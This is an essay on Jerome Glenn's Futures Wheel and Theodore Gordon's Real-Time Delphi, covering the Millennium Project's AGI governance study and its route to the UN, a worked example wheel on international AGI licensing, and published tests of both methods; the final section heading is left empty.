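# Jerome Glenn's Futures Wheel and the Real-Time Delphi in AI governance foresight

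## The two methods and their place in the Millennium Project's AGI studies

The Futures Wheel and the Real-Time Delphi are methods of futures research, the study of what could happen and what people might do about it. The American futurist Jerome Glenn devised the Futures Wheel in 1971, though the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* dates it to 1972. Theodore Gordon, co-author of the first published Delphi study, developed the Real-Time Delphi with Adam Pease. Glenn's think tank, the Millennium Project, has used the Real-Time Delphi to study how the world should govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that handles unfamiliar problems at least as well as people do.

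A Futures Wheel is a diagram with an event at the centre and rings of primary, secondary and tertiary consequences around it. It shows how one consequence might lead to another, but the basic version does not give probabilities. A Real-Time Delphi uses a single online questionnaire to collect a range of answers, with written reasons, from a chosen panel of experts. The questionnaire stays open for weeks, and panellists can see the group's results as they change and return to revise their own answers.

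In 1996, Glenn and Gordon co-founded the Millennium Project, a non-profit organisation in Washington, D.C. It works through Nodes, groups of institutions and individuals that mostly cover one country each. In an August 2026 press release, it reported over 70 Nodes and more than 4,500 experts who had taken part in its research (The Millennium Project, 2026).

Glenn and Gordon also edited *Futures Research Methodology*, Version 3.0 (2009), a handbook of 39 chapters and about 1,300 pages that sets out both methods. More than half the chapters are by the inventor of the method or someone who did much to develop it. Glenn wrote the chapter on the Futures Wheel, and Gordon wrote those on the Delphi and the Real-Time Delphi. The handbook is therefore a first-hand guide to procedure, but a weaker guide to how well the methods work, because the inventors also wrote the passages on strengths and weaknesses.

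### Why RAND devised the Delphi

In the early 1960s, researchers at RAND, a think tank in Santa Monica, California, wanted to forecast military technology and the political issues it might raise. Computer simulation was still primitive, so they turned to experts. In *The Delphi Method*, his chapter of the collection, Gordon reconstructed their reasoning: experts, particularly when they agree, are more likely than other people to be right about their own field. But face-to-face meetings made their judgments less reliable, because the loudest person could prevail over someone with a better argument, and people were reluctant to abandon opinions they had stated in front of their peers.

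Olaf Helmer, Nicholas Rescher, Norman Dalkey and others at RAND designed the Delphi to remove those pressures. It has two elements that Gordon considers irreducible, anonymity and feedback. In the original form, no panellist knew who else was taking part, so nobody could defer to a famous name or lose face by changing an answer. The researchers condensed the reasons behind the extreme answers, to give each the same weight however eloquently it was argued, and sent them back to the whole group. In some Delphis the anonymity is weaker, and the organisers promise only not to attribute statements to panellists by name.

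RAND had also run a little-known project on horse racing. Handicappers publish forecasts every day and the race results are known within 24 hours, so the researchers could look for a way of combining several forecasts that was more accurate than any single expert. The Millennium Project's panellists, by contrast, rated AGI governance institutions that nobody has built, so there are no outcomes to score their ratings against.

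The early record on technology is mixed. Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study drew on 82 panellists, including Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, and forecast breakthroughs to the year 2000 and beyond. Gordon later counted oral contraceptives, automated translation and organ transplants among the successes, and controlled fusion, limited weather control and a crewed landing on Mars among the misses. He was reviewing his own study, and he called the review cursory. It gives no total, so a hit rate cannot be calculated from it.

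Gordon makes modest claims for the method. He says that one panel's results do not predict how a larger population, or even a different Delphi panel, would answer. He values a Delphi for the ideas it brings out, including the arguments for positions the panel never agrees on.

### Three kinds of question

According to Gordon, planners generally bring three kinds of question to a Delphi. Forecasting questions are about when something will happen or what value a quantity will reach. Desirability questions are about whether something ought to happen, and why. Policy questions are about who should do what, when and at what cost, and Gordon insists that they also cover the purpose of the action.

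Questions about forecasts, desirability and policy may each need different experts. Forecasting requires people with first-hand knowledge of frontier research. Those people have no special authority on the moral, political and social aspects of desirability, and policy questions require an understanding of what institutions can do in practice.

The Project's own questions mix all three. The 22 questions in *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) include the likely path from today's AI to AGI, which is a forecast, and whether future AGIs should have rights, which is a matter of desirability. Another is what enforcement powers a UN convention on AGI would need. Most of the 55 people whose views the Project gathered were AI researchers or heads of technology companies, and a handful came from governments and international bodies. By Gordon's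 reasoning, this group is better placed to forecast the path to AGI than to judge what enforcement powers a convention would need.

The Project recognized this difficulty. For the survey that followed, it wanted politicians, international lawyers, diplomats, futurists and ethicists as well as AGI experts, and it recruited them through its Nodes and other contacts, according to The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024). A drawback of a mixed panel is that a diplomat's rating of an automatic off-switch has the same weight as an engineer's unless the analysts report each profession separately.

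### Three phases of research on AGI

The Millennium Project framed its study around the transition from artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) to AGI. In 2023, it defined AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel and complex problems, with strategies similar to or better than a human's. ANI has narrower purposes, and the Project included generative AI in this category, along with tools that diagnose cancer or drive a car. Artificial superintelligence is the stage beyond AGI, in which AI sets its own goals outside human control and understanding.

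The definition of AGI matters more now than it did in April 2024, when the Project could write that AGI did not exist yet. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Glenn's usage has also changed. His May 2026 slides for a UN audience, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), split AGI into three stages and defined the earliest as systems that can equal or surpass human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks. That definition does not require a system to edit its own code. The 2023 ratings concern the more demanding kind of system, so they do not automatically apply to whatever people call AGI today.

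On its web page about the study, The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, the Project attached a plain question to each phase. The methods differed from phase to phase:

| Phase | Question | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2023) | What are the issues? | Interviews, written answers, statements found online | Views of 55 people on 22 questions |
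| 2 (2023–24) | What to do about these issues? | Real-Time Delphi | Ratings of some 40 proposed rules and five governance models |
| 3 (2024–26) | How might this turn out? | Scenario writing | Five scenarios to 2035 |

In Phase 1, a steering committee wrote the 22 questions and picked 55 experts and thought leaders from the US, China, the UK, Canada, the EU and Russia. The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, paid for the work. Two people connected with the institute, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, are among the 55.

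It is unclear how many of the 55 took part. In his slides for The Millennium Project's *Planning Committee Meeting* (2023), Glenn reported that the team had interviewed about 25 leaders and "documented" another 30, but the next slide described all 55 as "given 22 questions". The Millennium Project's press release for Phase 1, *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (2023), had used the careful phrase "interviews and collected insights". Three years later, The Millennium Project was writing of "interviews with 55 leading AI thinkers", although by Glenn's count more than half of them were not interviewed.

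Some of the 30 may have sent written answers. The Millennium Project mentioned both written responses and views it collected from online statements, but gave no number for either. Its list of the 55 marks only one person, Sam Altman of OpenAI, as quoted from online sources. For most of the others, the list doesn't show whether they answered the Project or the team found their views online.

The 55 are not a panel in the Delphi sense. A panellist agrees to take part, sees what the others answered and why, and can then reconsider. Someone quoted from a podcast or a blog did none of this. Gordon accepts interviews in place of questionnaires, but he means interviews with invited people who are promised anonymity, whereas the Project published most of the Phase 1 views under the experts' names (six of the 55 appear as anonymous). The Project invited people to answer only the questions they preferred,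 so "most of the 55" would have no fixed denominator. It also printed ChatGPT's answers among the experts', although ChatGPT is not on the list.

Phase 1 is still adequate for its stated purpose, which was to "get all the AGI issues on the table". A collection of quotations can do that, though it cannot show how widely experts hold a view.

Phase 2 was a Real-Time Delphi based on the issues from Phase 1. It ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023 and drew people from 65 countries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the 55, had suggested putting the most powerful AI chips into a limited number of computing centres under international supervision, and this became one of the five governance models that the panel rated. Another model was a decentralised AGI that nobody owns. The example given for it was SingularityNET, the company of Ben Goertzel, who was also among the 55.

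Goertzel then wrote one of the Phase 3 scenarios. When The Millennium Project (2024) announced the first drafts in July 2024, the other four authors were Mariana Todorova, David Wood, Jose Cordeiro and Glenn. All five had taken part in an earlier phase, these four as members of the Phase 1 team. Todorova, Wood and Cordeiro also chaired or co-chaired Nodes.

Di Berardo (2026), in *Insights on AGI at the XVI HSE International Academic Conference*, summarised the five:

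- "Humanity Gets Lucky", in which countries cooperate early
- "ASI Awakens", built on decentralised models
- "Robotto-san Becomes Prime Minister", in which institutions evolve and take in the question of rights
- "UN AGI Governance", with a structured system at several levels under UN leadership
- "Too Little, Too Late", in which institutions fail

The last is probably a later version of a story that Wood posted on his blog in June 2024, about seven weeks before the Project's announcement, since its opening part has the same title. In *Dateline* (Wood, 2024), an isolated AI looks back from 2036 on the end of humanity. People ignore repeated warnings, from the real WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 to a fictional engineered pandemic in 2028. A coalition for safe superintelligence wins half-hearted pledges but leaves out the secretive developers who are moving fastest. Then the climate passes a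 tipping point, rival groups rush their systems into use, and nuclear weapons are launched by accident.

A story like this makes a failure easy to picture, and the appended suggestions for avoiding it are sensible enough. But it follows only one sequence of events, which its author chose. In November 2023, Glenn planned to "test several governance models in alternative detailed scenarios". Writing a scenario can expose a gap in a model, or a situation it has no answer to, but it can't show whether the model would work, because the writer decides whether it works in the scenario.

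The Project released the scenarios on 15 August 2026 in *Future AI–AGI: Issues, Governance, Scenarios*, a 169-page volume. Its three parts cover, in order, the issues from Phase 1, national and global approaches to governance, and the five scenarios.

There is no sign of a Futures Wheel in any phase. The Phase 2 report, the Project's press release for the 2026 volume, and its summary on the publication page, The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026), do not mention one. The Project's South Asian network, SAFN, announced Glenn's book *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* in *New Book Addresses Critical Challenges of Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). The book presents the Phase 1 views and the Phase 2 results and adds a scenario for 2050 and a set of recommendations, but none of its chapter headings refers to a wheel. A scenario author may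 have sketched one while drafting, but the Project does not list the wheel among its methods for AGI. It names the Real-Time Delphi, dialogues that the Nodes run, and Polis, an online tool with which large groups agree or disagree with short statements.

This is a little surprising, given that Glenn runs the Project. Phase 1 was about the serious outcomes that would follow if AGI went ungoverned or if governments handled it badly, and the Futures Wheel is designed to trace outcomes.

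The Millennium Project still uses the Real-Time Delphi. A new one, on how AGI might affect social coherence by 2035, is open until 31 December 2026 (Di Berardo, 2026, *Deadline extended*). The Project will write scenarios from the results, give them to national workshops, and use further Real-Time Delphis to assess the strategies the workshops recommend.

### The route to the United Nations

The AGI study reached the UN mainly through the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, which was founded in 1992 and consists of all former Presidents of the Assembly. Wood (2025) likened the Council to the British House of Lords in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, a post on his blog dw2. Based on the Project's study, the Council asked Glenn to form and chair a High-Level Expert Panel on AGI. The panel's report to the Assembly, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*,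 came out in May 2025, and the Project publicised it in *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). The Project also submitted *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* directly to the UN as its contribution on the Global Digital Compact.

Glenn assembled his panel himself, and it was much smaller than the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, with which it is easily confused. The UN Secretary-General convened that body in October 2023. It had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from over 2,000 nominations, and produced *Governing AI for Humanity*.

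Eight people served in their personal capacities on the panel Glenn chaired: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Lan Xue, Mariana Todorova, José Villalobos, Jaan Tallinn, Joon Ho Kwak and Renan Araujo. Bengio, Russell and Tallinn were among the 55 participants in Phase 1, and Todorova had worked on all three phases or their preparation. Including Glenn, five of the panel's nine members had already taken part in the Project's study, so agreement between the panel's recommendations and the Project's findings is weak evidence that either is right.

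## How to build and check a Futures Wheel on an AI question

Glenn devised the Futures Wheel in 1971, while he was a student at the Antioch Graduate School of Education. He first described it in print in spring 1972, in an article on teaching about the future, which may be why the Lifeboat Foundation dates it to 1972. Workshops at the University of Massachusetts spread the method in the early 1970s, and futurist trainers and consultants then took it up. It took longer to appear in textbooks. Hines (2025), in *Methodologies in Futures Studies and Foresight*, compared the main collections of futures methods. The wheel is missing from those of 1978 and 1997, but it is in Glenn and Gordon's handbook and in a 2015 manual from the UN Development Programme.

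### Drawing the rings

The handbook chapter, *The Futures Wheel* (Glenn, 2021), describes a kind of structured brainstorming that needs only paper, a pen and a group leader:

1. Write the event, trend or decision in the middle of the page and draw an oval around it.
2. Ask the group what necessarily goes with it, and write each answer at the end of a short spoke. These are the primary consequences.
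3. Ask the group to forget the centre and name the most likely consequences of each primary one. These form the second ring.
4. Do the same for the third ring, and stop when the picture is useful.
5. Edit the wheel to make it more realistic.

Setting the centre aside in step 3 keeps people from listing more effects of the central event in the wrong ring. But an entry may then follow from a primary consequence in general and not in the world the central event creates, so the editors should reread each chain from the centre outwards.

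David Bengston, a social scientist at the US Forest Service, gives more detailed guidance in *The Futures Wheel* (2015). He recommends describing the central change beforehand in a page or less, and using several groups of four to six people with different backgrounds. Each group should finish a ring before starting the next, because following one chain to its end encourages linear thinking. The rings grow quickly. A Forest Service wheel on ageing northern forests had 5 primary, 26 secondary and 122 tertiary consequences.

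### Fast listing or unanimity

Glenn allows two ways of filling the rings. In the fast one, people call out consequences with little or no evaluation and edit them at the end. In the slow one, the group discusses each suggestion and enters it only if everyone finds it plausible. Peter Wagschal called this the "rule of unanimity" in 1981. He argued that wheels lead to unexpected consequences so quickly that, without some restriction, a group ends up with speculation of little worth.

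Listing consequences quickly lets weak entries in early, and the group then builds on them. If it later strikes out a primary consequence that led to three secondary and nine tertiary ones, it loses those 12 entries too. Requiring unanimity excludes surprising ideas. If each of six people independently has a 10% chance of rejecting a sound but unusual idea, the idea survives only 53% of the time. People also have to object aloud, which brings back the pressure from senior or forceful colleagues that a Delphi's anonymity removes.

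Bengston wants even remote possibilities on the wheel, which is hard to combine with a veto over entries. Informed people disagree about a great deal on AI questions, so it is probably better to list consequences quickly, pause after each ring, and mark disputed entries without deleting them.

### Versions 2 and 3, and a wheel built online

Glenn was dissatisfied with the range of consequences that groups listed using the original wheel. Economists, for instance, tended to list economic effects and emphasize cultural or environmental ones less. His Version 2, which he has used in training since the late 1970s, requires the group to cover a set of domains chosen in advance. His example, on African economic integration, uses eight domains.

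The European Commission's *Futures Wheel*, a workshop worksheet, takes a similar approach, using five domains: social, technological, economic, environmental and political. Each participant spends 5 to 10 minutes adding one or two impacts per domain. The group then takes 20 minutes to clarify them and keeps the two most interesting in each domain. This keeps the wheel manageable, but the group may discard a consequence that is very likely but dull.

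Version 3 adds history by having one team identify the past forces that led to the event, another its present effects or correlates, and a third its future consequences. This makes room for contributions that don't fit the ordinary rings, such as how a trend began, but the resulting cone is hard to draw on paper.

Glenn also sketched how an international panel could build a wheel through an online Delphi in five rounds:

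1. The panel rates a list of events and suggests others.
2. It refines and ranks them.
3. It lists primary consequences of the highest-ranked events.
4. It sees these as a first ring and adds secondary consequences.
5. It sees both rings.

The size of each oval would show how many panellists named that consequence. The count is useful, but it isn't a probability, since many panellists may name a consequence because it comes easily to mind.

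### An example: international certification of AGI licences

The following wheel is a made-up example, and no panel or workshop has reviewed it. The central event is that a UN agency gains the power to certify national AGI licences, which resembles proposals that the Millennium Project's 2023 panel rated. National regulators license developers, the agency checks the licences against a common standard, and military systems are exempt. With six domains and one primary consequence in each, the first ring could be:

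- **Political:** governments without an AI regulator create one.
- **Economic:** developers move AGI projects to the countries that issue certified licences fastest.
- **Technological:** developers tune their systems to pass the agency's tests.
- **Legal:** courts have to decide which systems count as AGI.
- **Military:** governments shift AGI work into defence programmes that need no licence.
- **Social:** people take a certified licence as proof that a system is safe.

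The economic branch, written out in full, has three secondary and nine tertiary consequences:

| Secondary consequence | Tertiary consequences |
|---|---|
| Countries shorten their reviews to attract developers | Reviewers miss dangerous faults; the agency tightens the common standard; insurers demand their own tests |
| AGI data centres cluster in a few countries | Electricity prices rise there; those countries gain enough influence to weaken the common standard; other countries depend on them for AGI services |
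| Countries with slow reviews lose AI specialists | Their regulators struggle to hire; their companies pay more for expertise; they block AGI services licensed elsewhere |

If every branch grew at this rate, the wheel would have 6 primary, 18 secondary and 54 tertiary consequences, or 78 entries around the centre.

Take the chain in which developers move, countries shorten their reviews, and reviewers miss dangerous faults. If each link has a 70% chance once the one before it has happened, the whole chain has a chance of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. At 50% per link, it has 12.5%. Both figures assume that the agency already has its new power. If that had only a 20% chance, they would fall to about 7% and 2.5%. (Reviewers could also miss faults for unrelated reasons, so these are the chances of the chain and not of the faults.)

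The wheel doesn't show any of this, and it puts tertiary consequences in the same kind of oval as primary ones. On the same assumptions, one would expect about 19 of the 54 tertiary consequences to come about through their chains if each link has a 70% chance, and about 7 if each has a 50% chance, but the wheel doesn't show which ones.

### Faults and repairs

Glenn's list of the method's weaknesses includes the lack of probabilities and the lack of timing, which is more serious for AI. The rings put consequences in order within a chain but give no dates. A government may need years to create a regulator, while a developer can move a project in months, so a tertiary consequence in one branch may arrive before a primary one in another. People also disagree about whether AGI is years away or already here. If it is years away, the agency can write its tests before the systems exist, but if it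 is already here, the agency has to license systems that people already use, and much of the first ring would change.

The other serious problem for AI is that states and firms react to each other. Glenn counts revealing feedback loops among the wheel's strengths, and gives the example of highways that bring more drivers, more congestion and then more highways. But the basic rings only run outwards, so a loop is missed unless someone draws it. In the licensing example, a tighter common standard would make fast countries less attractive, which would weaken the primary consequence that started the branch. Firms can also act on what they expect. A developer might rush a system out before the agency opens, so that a consequence comes before the event at the centre.

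The example also contradicts itself, since the agency tightens the common standard in one chain and a few countries weaken it in another. Glenn found a similar pair, "more control" and "less control", in a wheel that the futurist David Snyder made with the US National Security Agency. Glenn suggests that revealing such contradictions may be a strength, because the pair showed that managers could respond to the same event in different ways. This seems right when the aim is to find questions. The contradiction here raises the question of who will control the standard, though the wheel can't be used to answer it.

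Mistaking correlation for cause is harder to fix. Countries with fast licensing might also have cheap electricity and generous subsidies, and developers might be moving there for those instead. According to Glenn, people originally built wheels by asking what necessarily correlates with an event, but now they usually ask about its consequences, "as if we can really ascertain the causal relations".

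Finally, he accepts that a wheel is no better than the collective judgement of the people who make it. His general reply is that its output is input to further analysis, and that nobody should read the entries as what will happen. That is a good defence of the wheel as a first step, but it only holds if someone takes the next one. The main repairs are cheap:

| Fault | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
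| No timing | Put an earliest and a latest date on each entry | The dates are still guesses |
| No probabilities | Estimate each link, given the one before, and multiply along the chain | Small errors compound |
| Missing reactions | Draw feedback arrows, including to the centre | Arrows show direction, not strength |
| Contradictory entries | Write down the conditions under which each would hold | Both conditions may be possible |
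| Dependence on one group | Have a second group make its own wheel before it sees the first | Similar people share blind spots |
| Correlation taken for cause | Ask what else could produce both things | The answer needs evidence from outside the wheel |

Joel Barker's Implications Wheel, a variant of the Futures Wheel, has groups score each consequence for likelihood and desirability. Bengston writes that analysts can use these scores to find very desirable consequences that are unlikely and very undesirable ones that are likely, and then look for policies that would change the odds. Glenn refers readers to the Futures Polygon, which addresses some of the wheel's problems with timing and probability. Hines regards the Polygon as a variation on the wheel.

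### Tests of wheels on AI

Three studies published in 2026 tested Futures Wheels on AI products. Daniele Quercia of Nokia Bell Labs co-wrote all three, so they are not fully independent. The studies counted consequences or had people rate them, but none checked whether the consequences occurred. None dealt with a governance institution like the one in the example.

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 people for *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*. Groups used a Futures Wheel with the unanimity rule, empathy mapping (imagining what one user sees, thinks and feels), or free-form brainstorming. Half of the workshops had an AI assistant. For a companion chatbot, the two structured methods clearly beat free-form brainstorming, so the researchers dropped it when they moved on to an AI system for allocating kidneys.

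With the assistant, groups produced 48% more benefits, risks and mitigations for the chatbot, and raters found them more plausible but hardly more novel. The average novelty of the risks was 1.83 out of 3 with AI and 1.80 without. For the kidney system, the only quality gains were more distinctive risks and more effective mitigations. The paper reports a 22% increase in quantity for that system, but the counts in its results table (138 with AI and 98 without) give 41%. The figures also pool the wheel with the other methods. The design works out to one workshop per combination of method, product and AI condition, so differences between conditions could easily be due to who took part.

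Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, used the Futures Wheel to test two starting lists of risks. They divided 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, into 11 teams and asked them to map the risks of a companion chatbot. Five teams started from a list written by AI practitioners, and six from an equally long list generated by a network of AI agents playing different stakeholders.

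| Average risks per team | Practitioners' list | AI agents' list |
|---|---|---|
| First ring | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The whole gain was in the outer rings, where people usually find consequences harder to imagine. But the researchers counted and categorised the teams' risks without rating their quality, and no team worked without a list. The wheels also branched little. The teams with the practitioners' list averaged one secondary risk for each primary one, compared with about five in Bengston's typical wheel, so their wheels were closer to a handful of separate chains.

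Language models can also make the whole wheel. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, gave six copies of GPT-4.1 mini different attitudes to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic, and had each work through three rings. They did this 30 times for each of four products: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app for arranging assisted dying. An average run produced 86 to 110 consequences, depending on the product. Removing benefits and duplicates left 27 to 47 distinct risks. For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople made wheels individually, some with AI help. Without AI help, the experts came up with 7 to 17 distinct risks per product and the laypeople with 14 to 20.

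Expert raters judged 93% of the agents' risks to be systemic, meaning that they could spread widely through society. For most of the unaided human wheels, the share was between 12% and 43%. But the agents had instructions to end each chain with a systemic consequence, so the 93% partly measures how well they followed instructions. In Govers and colleagues' workshops, the humans' risks were more systemic than the AI's, which were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do. Raters in Fröhling and colleagues' study also considered the human risks less novel but more likely and more severe. Because the people in that study worked alone, it provides little evidence about how agents compare with a group that argues over each ring.

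The agents also failed to name any environmental risks for the four products, and in trial runs two other models, including the larger GPT-5, produced almost none. Seven senior specialists who reviewed the lists for the toy, the griefbot and the assisted-dying app added 19 risks, including electronic waste from discarded toys and a child telling only the toy about being abused. Version 2 addresses gaps like the missing environmental risks by requiring entries in every domain, and the researchers suggest similarly prompting future agents by domain.

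## How to run a Real-Time Delphi, and what tests of it show

Gordon estimates that each round of a conventional Delphi takes about three weeks and a three-round study takes at least three to four months, and some panellists drop out before the end. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave a grant to Adam Pease's company, Articulate Software, because it wanted a faster way to collect judgments in tactical situations. In 2006 *RT Delphi*, by Gordon and Pease, described a Delphi without rounds. Its example, from the Millennium Project, set priorities among strategies against terrorism by a single deranged individual.

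The Project soon used the method to choose developments for a set of energy scenarios. Gordon (2007), in *Energy forecasts using a “Roundless” approach to running a Delphi study*, judged the results as rich as those of a conventional Delphi. However, he was judging a method he had invented, and rich results are not necessarily accurate.

### Choosing the panel

Gordon suggests making a matrix, with the skills the study needs as columns and possible panellists as rows. The organisers tick the skills each person would bring. For a study of AGI governance, the columns might include treaty law, chip manufacturing, computer security and weapons inspection. If a column is empty, the organisers can see that the skill is missing before they send invitations, but the matrix won't show them a skill they didn't think to list.

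Organizers can find panelists through publications, institutions, or recommendations from other experts. Searching publications misses people who know the subject but don't write about it. Asking experts for names is quick, but Gordon warns that it can produce a clique.

Most panels have 15 to 35 members. Gordon expects 35% to 75% of the people invited to accept, and 40% to 75% of participants to respond. If both ranges apply, an organiser who wants 30 completed questionnaires needs to send between 54 and 215 invitations. At the upper end, only about one in seven of the people invited completes the questionnaire, and those who do probably have stronger views on the subject than those who don't.

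The organisers also have to decide whether to weight everyone's answers equally. Some researchers have asked panellists to rate their own expertise and given more weight to those who rated themselves as experts. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, reported that self-ratings generally had no significant correlation with individual performance, although subgroups of more confident people did slightly better than the whole group. Gordon adds that people with useful suggestions may keep quiet if they first have to admit to knowing little.

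### Writing and piloting the questions

A common mistake is to put two things into one question. Gordon's example is "When will bicycles be made mostly of plastics and used in urban transportation?" Two panellists could agree about plastics and still give very different dates. Gordon himself does this in a draft question on nuclear proliferation, where panellists give each measure a single rating for being "effective and practical". He describes separate ratings for the two only later. On the combined scale, panellists have no sensible way to rate a treaty that would work but that no government would sign.

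Wording also affects people's answers. They respond differently to a treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, so Gordon suggests trying out the same question in different forms. He also wants a small group to fill in the questionnaire and then discuss what they thought each question meant. The questionnaire should leave out questions that someone can answer by looking up a fact or calculating it.

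The organisers can write the list of options themselves or begin with an open question to about ten experts. The first method is faster, but the panel then rates only what the organisers thought of. Letting panellists add options during the survey reduces this problem, though late additions receive fewer ratings.

### Opening the site and showing the results

The first panellists have no group answer to see, and the next few see the average of only a handful of people. One solution, which Steiner describes in *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis*, is to hide the results until a set number of people have finished. Steiner co-founded the company behind Durvey, a Real-Time Delphi tool with this setting. Another is to recruit a balanced group to answer first. Either way, early panellists have an influence that later ones don't, so it matters who they are.

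A more important choice is whether panellists rate an item before or after they see the group's answer. If they rate it first, the organisers have a record of each person's independent opinion and can compare it with the final rating. If they see the group's answer first, the survey goes a little faster, but nobody can later separate a panellist's own opinion from the group's influence.

Gordon recommends reporting the median and the spread of answers, because a few extreme answers can shift the mean a lot. But his sample display for a Real-Time Delphi starts with an average, 46.58 from 60 answers. It also divides the range from 10 to 100 into five equal bands, which contain 14, 18, 13, 13 and 2 answers. The bands are much more informative than the average because they show that the panel had no common view below 82.

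Some platforms flag an answer that is far from the group's and ask for a written reason. This brings out arguments that panellists might not otherwise share, but it makes dissent more work than agreement. Gordon concedes that people without strong opinions may change their answers to avoid writing. Durvey can let panellists "like" comments, which saves reading time but also lets a comment's popularity influence them, and the method is meant to keep out social pressure.

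The organisers then invite people back, because the group's answers have changed since the early panellists saw them. People who return may not be typical of the panel, so the report should say how many did. Finally, the organisers close the site, either when they're satisfied with the answers or on a date fixed in advance. A fixed date is safer, because otherwise they may be tempted to stop when the results look good.

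The Millennium Project first ran its Real-Time Delphis on a website that Gordon developed, and later on its own Global Futures Intelligence System and a platform called 4CF HalnyX. Today it uses only 4CF HalnyX 2.0, which experienced Delphi practitioners designed in close cooperation with the Project. The Project promotes the platform partly as a way to "drive meaningful consensus with ease", though Gordon values the method partly for the disagreements it brings out.

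### The initial condition effect in numbers

Suppose 100 people rate a proposal from 1 to 10. The first ten are enthusiasts, and their ratings average 8. The other 90 think it deserves a 5, but each sees the current mean before answering and moves their rating a third of the way towards it.

The first of the 90 sees a mean of 8 and enters a 6, which lowers the displayed mean to 7.82. The next person sees 7.82 and enters 5.94. As the mean falls, it raises later answers by less, but the effect never quite disappears. The final mean is about 5.65, compared with 5.30 if nobody had seen the group's answers.

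| Situation | Final mean |
|---|---|
| Nobody sees the group's answers | 5.30 |
| Enthusiasts answer first; later panellists move a third of the way | 5.65 |
| Enthusiasts answer last and move a third of the way | 5.20 |
| Enthusiasts answer first; one later panellist in seven adopts the displayed mean and the rest don't move | 5.42 |

The second and third rows have the same 100 people with the same private opinions, but the order in which they arrive changes the result by 0.45 points. Inviting the enthusiasts back would reduce this difference only slightly. If all ten returned at the end and moved a third of the way to 5.65, the mean would fall to about 5.57.

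### A randomised comparison with three rounds

Quirke, Battin and colleagues (2023) compared a Real-Time Delphi with a three-round Delphi in *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*. They used both to choose the outcomes that every trial of treatments for neonatal encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function in newborns, should measure. They randomly assigned 222 parents, healthcare workers and researchers to the two formats, 111 to each. The panellists rated the importance of outcomes such as seizures and survival from 1 to 9.

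| | Real-Time Delphi | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 92 people (83%) | 60 people (54%) |
| Time open | 14 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Outcomes accepted | 65 | 50 |
| Outcomes undecided | 21 | 30 |
| Outcomes rejected | 6 | 12 |
| Standard deviation of ratings, first to final | 1.92 to 1.87 | 2.17 to 2.08 |

The Real-Time Delphi kept more participants than the three-round version because it had no later rounds in which they could drop out. In the three-round version, 85% completed the first round, 65% the second and 54% the third.

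The abstract says that the two panels prioritised 26 of the 92 outcomes differently, though the itemised list contains 25. In no case did one panel accept an outcome that the other rejected. The real-time panel was more favourable in 23 of the 25 cases. For example, it accepted sepsis and hearing impairment, which the other panel left undecided.

The trial can't establish that the real-time format makes people rate outcomes more generously. An outcome could qualify if at least 70% of parents rated it 7 or higher, and only 27 parents finished the third round, so each parent accounted for almost four percentage points. The trial also had no second panel using the same format, and Gordon's warning about comparing panels implies that two Real-Time Delphis might have disagreed on a similar number of outcomes.

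Real-time panellists kept most of their first ratings. Quirke and colleagues had seeded the site with 17 people, who never changed 93.3% of their ratings. Later recruits, who rated each outcome before seeing the group's answer, never changed 85.9% of theirs. That is why only one person in seven changes their rating in the last row of the illustration.

People who did revise moved a long way, and later recruits ended up closer to the group. According to the researchers' model, the first recruit's revisions closed 78% of the gap to the final group mean, and the last recruit's closed all of it. Seeding had not removed the initial condition effect. Part of the pattern may be arithmetic, because late recruits saw a mean already close to its final value, and copying it would bring them nearer the final mean than copying an earlier one. Panellists gave their first ratings before seeing the group's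 answer, so the initial condition effect could only work through revisions. It could well be larger in a survey that shows the group's answer first.

Quirke and colleagues concluded that the real-time format had "considerable benefits", citing lower dropout, shorter time and better convergence. The first two are well supported. The claim of better convergence rests only on the ratings that real-time panellists changed, whose standard deviation fell from 2.07 to 1.68. Across all ratings, the spread narrowed slightly less in the real-time version than in the three-round one, and the real-time narrowing was not statistically significant. The trial also can't show which format produces more accurate forecasts, because it measured priorities, and there is no correct answer about which outcomes matter most to a sick newborn's family.

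An earlier comparison by Gnatzy and colleagues (2011) found no significant differences between the formats in how people responded to feedback or in the final results. But Quirke and colleagues point out that it used datasets from different participants, times and places, which could have masked real differences. Heiko von der Gracht, a co-author of the 2011 study, had also developed a Real-Time Delphi platform. Together, the two studies make it reasonable to choose the real-time format for convenience, but they don't show that either format is more accurate.

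### Does a Delphi make experts more accurate?

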